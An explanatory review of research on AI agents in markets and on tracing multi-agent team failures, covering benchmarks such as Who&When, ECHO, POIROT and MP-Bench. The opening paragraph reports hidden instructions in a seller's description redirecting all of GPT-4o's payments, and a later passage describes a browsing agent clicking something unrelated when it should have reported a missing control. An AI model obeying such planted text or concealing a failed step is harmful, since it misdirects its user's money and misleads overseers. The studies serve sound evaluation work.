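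The experiments compare markets that each use a single model, so they don't show how a customer with a GPT-5 agent would fare against sellers using Claude or Gemini. In the test closest to a change of opponent, one business put manipulative text in its description. Fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o, hidden instructions redirected all payments to the manipulative business. GPT-4o's results against honest sellers would not have revealed this weakness. The markets were also static, so sellers could not learn which buyers were easy to mislead.

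### What is good for the owner and for everyone

Consumer welfare covers only the buyers' results. If an agent bargains a restaurant down by $5, consumer welfare rises by $5 and the restaurant's income falls by the same amount. The measure suits a customer choosing an agent, but someone judging the whole market needs the sellers' results too.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports how consumers and firms split the surplus, the total value of trade above its cost, when agents set prices. In a simulated market where every firm sells the same product, consumers got 95% of the surplus when copies of one pricing agent competed with each other, and 72% to 84% when that agent competed with standard learning algorithms. With copies of a different pricing agent, consumers got only 15%. The total surplus was the same in all these cases, so an evaluator who looked only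 at the total would have found no difference.

In a second market, where the products differed, high prices also drove away buyers and reduced total welfare. Some groups of agents lost 15% of the welfare that ordinary competition would have produced, compared with 13.7% under a single monopolist. The loss was larger because these agents set prices above the level that maximizes the firms' joint profit, which hurt the firms as well as their customers.

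The Concordia contest mostly avoids this conflict. Its organizers chose situations in which an agent does well for itself only by finding gains that others share. This makes an individual score a reasonable measure of cooperation, but the contest leaves out cases where an agent's owner profits at everyone else's expense.

Melting Pot's main score counts only the tested agents, but Leibo and colleagues also measured how the background players fared. Agents trained on the group's reward scored lower on average than agents trained on their own reward, but the background players usually received more reward when they played with them. People who have to share a road or a market with such agents might therefore prefer the ones trained on the group's reward, even though the main score ranks them lower.

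## Studies that trace a team's failure to one agent

When a team of agents fails, its developer wants to know which agent to fix. The trajectory shows what each agent did and in what order, but the cause is often unclear because a mistake can pass through several agents before it does visible harm.

Suppose three agents have to work out the cost of a trip with a $100 train ticket and three nights in a hotel. The researcher finds a room at $200 a night but writes only "hotel: $200". The calculator adds the two figures and gets $300. The checker confirms that 200 + 100 = 300 and submits the answer, which should have been $700.

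The researcher made the first mistake, and adding "per night" would have prevented the failure. The checker, whose job was to catch mistakes, could also have prevented it by comparing the figure with the hotel's page. A developer could fairly blame either one. The calculator could also have asked how many nights the price covered. Blaming one agent doesn't settle which to improve, since a better checker might also catch other agents' mistakes.

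*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real run in which an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist. Instead of reporting this, the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated. The agents tried four plans during the run, and different plans went wrong at different points, so choosing one step as the cause of the whole failure is partly arbitrary.

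### Fourteen kinds of team failure

Classifying a team's failures is a more modest goal than tracing each one to an agent. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected trajectories from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Experts read about 150 of them and identified 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled failures of these kinds in a collection of 1,642 trajectories.

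To check that people understood the categories in the same way, the researchers had experts label 15 trajectories independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the labellers agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If chance alone produced 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that they agreed 94% of the time.

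The 14 kinds of failure fall into three categories. The shares differ between versions of the paper, and papers such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote the older ones.

| Category | Examples | Share, earlier version | Share, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 42% | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 37% | 32% |
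| Checking the work | Stopping too early, incomplete or wrong checks | 21% | 24% |

These percentages are shares of the failures found, and one run can contain several failures, so the 44% figure doesn't mean that 44% of failed runs failed because of their design.

High agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not that they identify causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that someone reading a finished trajectory can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened in the same run. They note that Cemri and colleagues reported verification failures to be common in successful runs too, so a missing check may cause one run to fail and make no difference in another. Cemri and colleagues also tested changes to a team's design, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%. This is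 better evidence that design matters, but it doesn't show that the label on any particular run is right.

The teams used older models such as GPT-4o, so the shares may not apply to current systems. Some of the problems persist in newer models. When Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, they still found agents that agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

Later work has also found failures that don't fit one category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three failures by teams that forecast probabilities. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and in another, later agents didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Both fit Cemri and colleagues' list, but the third, in which agents drifted toward a midpoint as they tried to agree, has no clear place on it. *Understanding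 Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes can interact.

### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the first standard test of failure attribution. It contains 184 trajectories of failed runs, some from teams that people designed and others from teams that software assembled. For each one, human annotators named the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest action that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

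In the trip example, correcting any of the three agents would have saved the run, so the rule selects the researcher. The rule picks out one agent for every failure, but which agent it picks is a matter of convention. An evaluator who instead chose the last agent that could have prevented the failure would name the checker.

The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Giving a model the whole trajectory at once worked best for identifying the agent, while having it read the trajectory step by step worked better for locating the error.

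Some of the difficulty came from the prompt. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and reminded GPT-4o of the guidance that the human annotators had followed. On the teams that people designed, these two changes raised its accuracy in naming the step from 6% to 24% when it was given the task's correct answer.

### Hierarchical attribution and POIROT

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025) proposed a method called ECHO in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* It shows a model the steps around a suspected error in full and more distant steps in increasingly short summaries. Three copies of the model then analyze the run separately, each with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or to look for broad patterns. ECHO weights each copy's vote by its stated confidence.

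The table gives each method's accuracy on Who&When, in percent, when the method isn't given the task's correct answer, which is usually unavailable after a real failure.

| Method | Agent, designed teams | Agent, automatic teams | Step, designed teams | Step, automatic teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 29.1 | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole trajectory at once | 52.9 | 53.0 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
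| Step by step | 34.3 | 28.3 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| ECHO | 67.9 | 67.2 | 26.8 | 27.2 |

ECHO is clearly better at naming the agent. It is also much better at naming the step for the designed teams, whose runs are long, but only 8 points better than guessing for the automatic teams. When the methods are given the correct answer, the step-by-step method almost matches ECHO on the automatic teams (27.4% against 28.8%).

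On designed teams, also with the answer provided, ECHO scored 28.1% at identifying the step, compared with 6.0% for reading the whole trajectory at once. GPT-4o achieved most of that improvement with just numbered steps and a reminder. The models differ, so these figures don't rank the two approaches, but they suggest that an elaborate method should have to beat a well-written prompt. ECHO also used about three times as many tokens as reading the trajectory once, but extra tokens alone don't guarantee better results, since the step-by-step method used more than ECHO.

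*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) asks a team's own agents to identify which of them caused the failure. Each agent reviews what it did and what it saw the others do. In the full procedure, the agents then read one another's reviews, question each other and vote in private. The paper compares the agents with one outside evaluator that uses the same model and reads the whole trajectory. Neither the agents nor the evaluator is given the task's correct answer.

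| Model | Outside evaluator | POIROT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 50.4% |

These percentages are accuracies for naming the responsible agent in 121 runs by automatic teams. They are not comparable with ECHO's 67.2%, because the same method, having one model read the whole trajectory, scored 53.0% in Banerjee and colleagues' comparison and between 30.6% and 40.5% here. The model, the prompt or the scoring must make a large difference.

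The scoring also favors POIROT. Its last step always names the true number of culprits, which is one in these runs. The outside evaluator can name several culprits or none, and either counts as a wrong answer. With two to four agents per team, choosing one at random would be right about 36% of the time, which is better than the DeepSeek evaluator did. Some of that evaluator's errors may come from not knowing there was exactly one culprit. Asking it for its single most likely suspect would show whether they do.

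A second comparison avoids the problem because it varies only what the agents see before they vote. On the 121 Who&When runs, accuracy did not differ significantly whether the agents voted straight from the trajectory, after reviewing their own work, or after a full discussion. On a simulated trading firm with twelve agents and deliberately inserted faults, discussion lowered accuracy. With DeepSeek, agents that reviewed the run and voted independently were right 85% of the time, compared with 36% when they read each other's reviews before voting.

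The trading data contained an odd but harmless feature: some financial results were dated later than the simulated day. Most agents mentioned this in their reviews. After reading that other agents had noticed it too, many also voted for the analyst that handled those results. That analyst was not at fault but received as many votes as the agent that was. Shared mistakes make a vote on blame less reliable, as they do a vote on an answer. Letting the agents question each other raised accuracy again, but only to 67%.

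### When experts name different steps

All of these accuracy figures depend on the answer key. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is often no single correct culprit, because people have different ideas of how the team should have approached the task. One analyst may expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code.

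The MP-Bench benchmark keeps experts' disagreements about which steps caused a failure. Three experts independently reviewed 289 trajectories. They marked every step they considered a cause of failure, explained why and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

Only some of this disagreement reflects considered differences of opinion. Some experts may mark more steps than others, or miss an error in a long trajectory. The experts also marked every harmful step rather than only the decisive one, which leaves more room to disagree. Discussing their answers would show how many differences were oversights, but might pressure the experts into a false consensus.

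MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. It runs a model several times, ranks the steps by how often the model marked them, and compares the two rankings. The measure is based on

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where gᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step that the model put in place i. Dividing by the best possible value gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose all three experts marked step 4 and one expert marked step 9. A model that ranks step 4 first gets 1. A model that ranks them the other way round gets (1 + 3/1.585) / (3 + 1/1.585), or about 0.80. On a test that accepted only step 4, the second model's first choice would get nothing.

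On the teams that people designed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 by this measure, compared with 0.24 for random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly at attribution on earlier benchmarks because of the benchmarks' assumptions, not because the models lacked the ability. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they changed the trajectories, the models and the scoring together and did not rescore the Who&When results.

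Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by rechecking 29 of the Who&When cases. They considered the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had tried several plans. In 5, the blame lay between agents, and in 7, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some cases had more than one of these problems.

| Accuracy in naming the step | 15 cases with clear labels | 14 cases with uncertain labels |
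|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

For GPT-5, leaving out the uncertain cases would raise accuracy from about 31% to 53%. Ma and colleagues began checking the labels after seeing where models disagreed with them, so they may have been quicker to doubt those labels. Even so, the older scores probably count some reasonable answers as wrong. GPT-5 still missed about half of the clear cases, so the higher score doesn't show that models are good at this task.

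### Reading a trajectory and rerunning it

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Someone who only reads the trajectory has to imagine that outcome, but an evaluator who can restore the team to an earlier point can change one action, let the agents continue and see whether they succeed.

Ma and colleagues tested suspected causes by editing an orchestrator's plan or its messages to other agents and rerunning the failed attempts. The edits turned 18% to 28% of these attempts into successes on two sets of general-assistant tasks. The reruns confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes and left the rest undecided. A rerun may fail again because the suspicion was wrong, because the agents ignored the edit, or because a second error was enough to cause a failure.

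A successful rerun has its own ambiguity, because the run might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They rerun the failed attempt several times with the changed action and several times with the original action, and calculate

causal repair = success rate with the change − success rate without it.

If the changed action succeeds in four of five reruns and the original in one of five, the causal repair is 60 percentage points. With so few reruns, the standard error is about 25 points, so the estimate for a single failure is imprecise even when the effect is this large. An average over many failures is much more reliable.

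Canale and Soulis applied this test to 62 failures in a simulated online shop, choosing failures that rarely corrected themselves. Each failure involved a single agent, so there were no other agents to react to the change. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action per failure. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

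They also cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a rerun could confirm. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to change the last step, its causal repair fell by 17.1 points. A method can therefore score well on labelled trajectories by blaming the last step and still be of little use for repairing agents.

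But a repair that works doesn't necessarily address the original cause. In the trip example, reruns would show a developer that correcting either the researcher or the checker is enough. That is useful, but it wouldn't settle which agent deserves the blame. Canale and Soulis make the same distinction, and credit a model for an effective change whether or not the change addresses the earliest cause.

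Restoring the earlier state exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. Although every recorded detail of the saved states matched, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20%. The saved states left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched.

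The restored copies matched each other in all 24 cases, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the fault. An evaluator also has to compare a restored run with the original. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but the fault's effect on runs with a real model is unknown.

An exact rerun may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers, because its output can vary even at temperature 0. The evaluator then has to run both the original and the changed version repeatedly. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids rerunning the full task because of the cost and because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats a step many times, compares the range of outcomes, and uses Shapley values when several steps interact. Its validation so far covers only artificial cases with known causes.

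Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 labelled failures by replaying the beginning of successful runs and then inserting one error into each. However, inserted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in *Who&When Pro* that can help a model guess the label. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones, so a different mix of the two would have changed the result.

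Reading trajectories still takes much less work than rerunning agents, and sometimes it is the only option. A company can't restart another company's agent from an earlier step, or take back an email an agent has sent. A trajectory can show that the researcher left out "per night" and that the checker had access to the hotel's page. It can also suggest what to test, but we can only infer whether a different action would have saved the run until someone tries it.

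### Eight agents tested as one

Developers face the same difficulty when a team succeeds and they want to know which parts helped. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) presents PAWNI, a pipeline of eight agents that helps people write prompts. It asks the user questions, draws on a store of advice about similar tasks, drafts a prompt and has several models judge the draft before the user gets it.

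Four people each tried a complex task with PAWNI and without it. Their prompts contained 91% of the recommended elements with PAWNI and 42% without, and their average workload rating fell from 39.6 to 21.7. With PAWNI, everyone got a satisfactory answer from the model in one turn, compared with 1 to 12 turns without it. (The single turn doesn't include answering PAWNI's questions.)

This comparison tests the pipeline as a whole, so it can't show whether the benefit comes from the questions, the stored advice, the judges or just the list of 18 prompt elements that PAWNI works from. It also doesn't show that eight agents are necessary, since one agent with the same list might do as well. The rise from 42% to 91% is partly to be expected, because PAWNI is designed to include those 18 elements.

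Sankar and colleagues call their study exploratory, describe the design of the system as their main contribution, and warn that the effect sizes are unstable with four participants. To find out which agents matter, they would have to test eight more versions of the pipeline, each with one agent removed, and compare the full pipeline with a single agent that asks the same questions.
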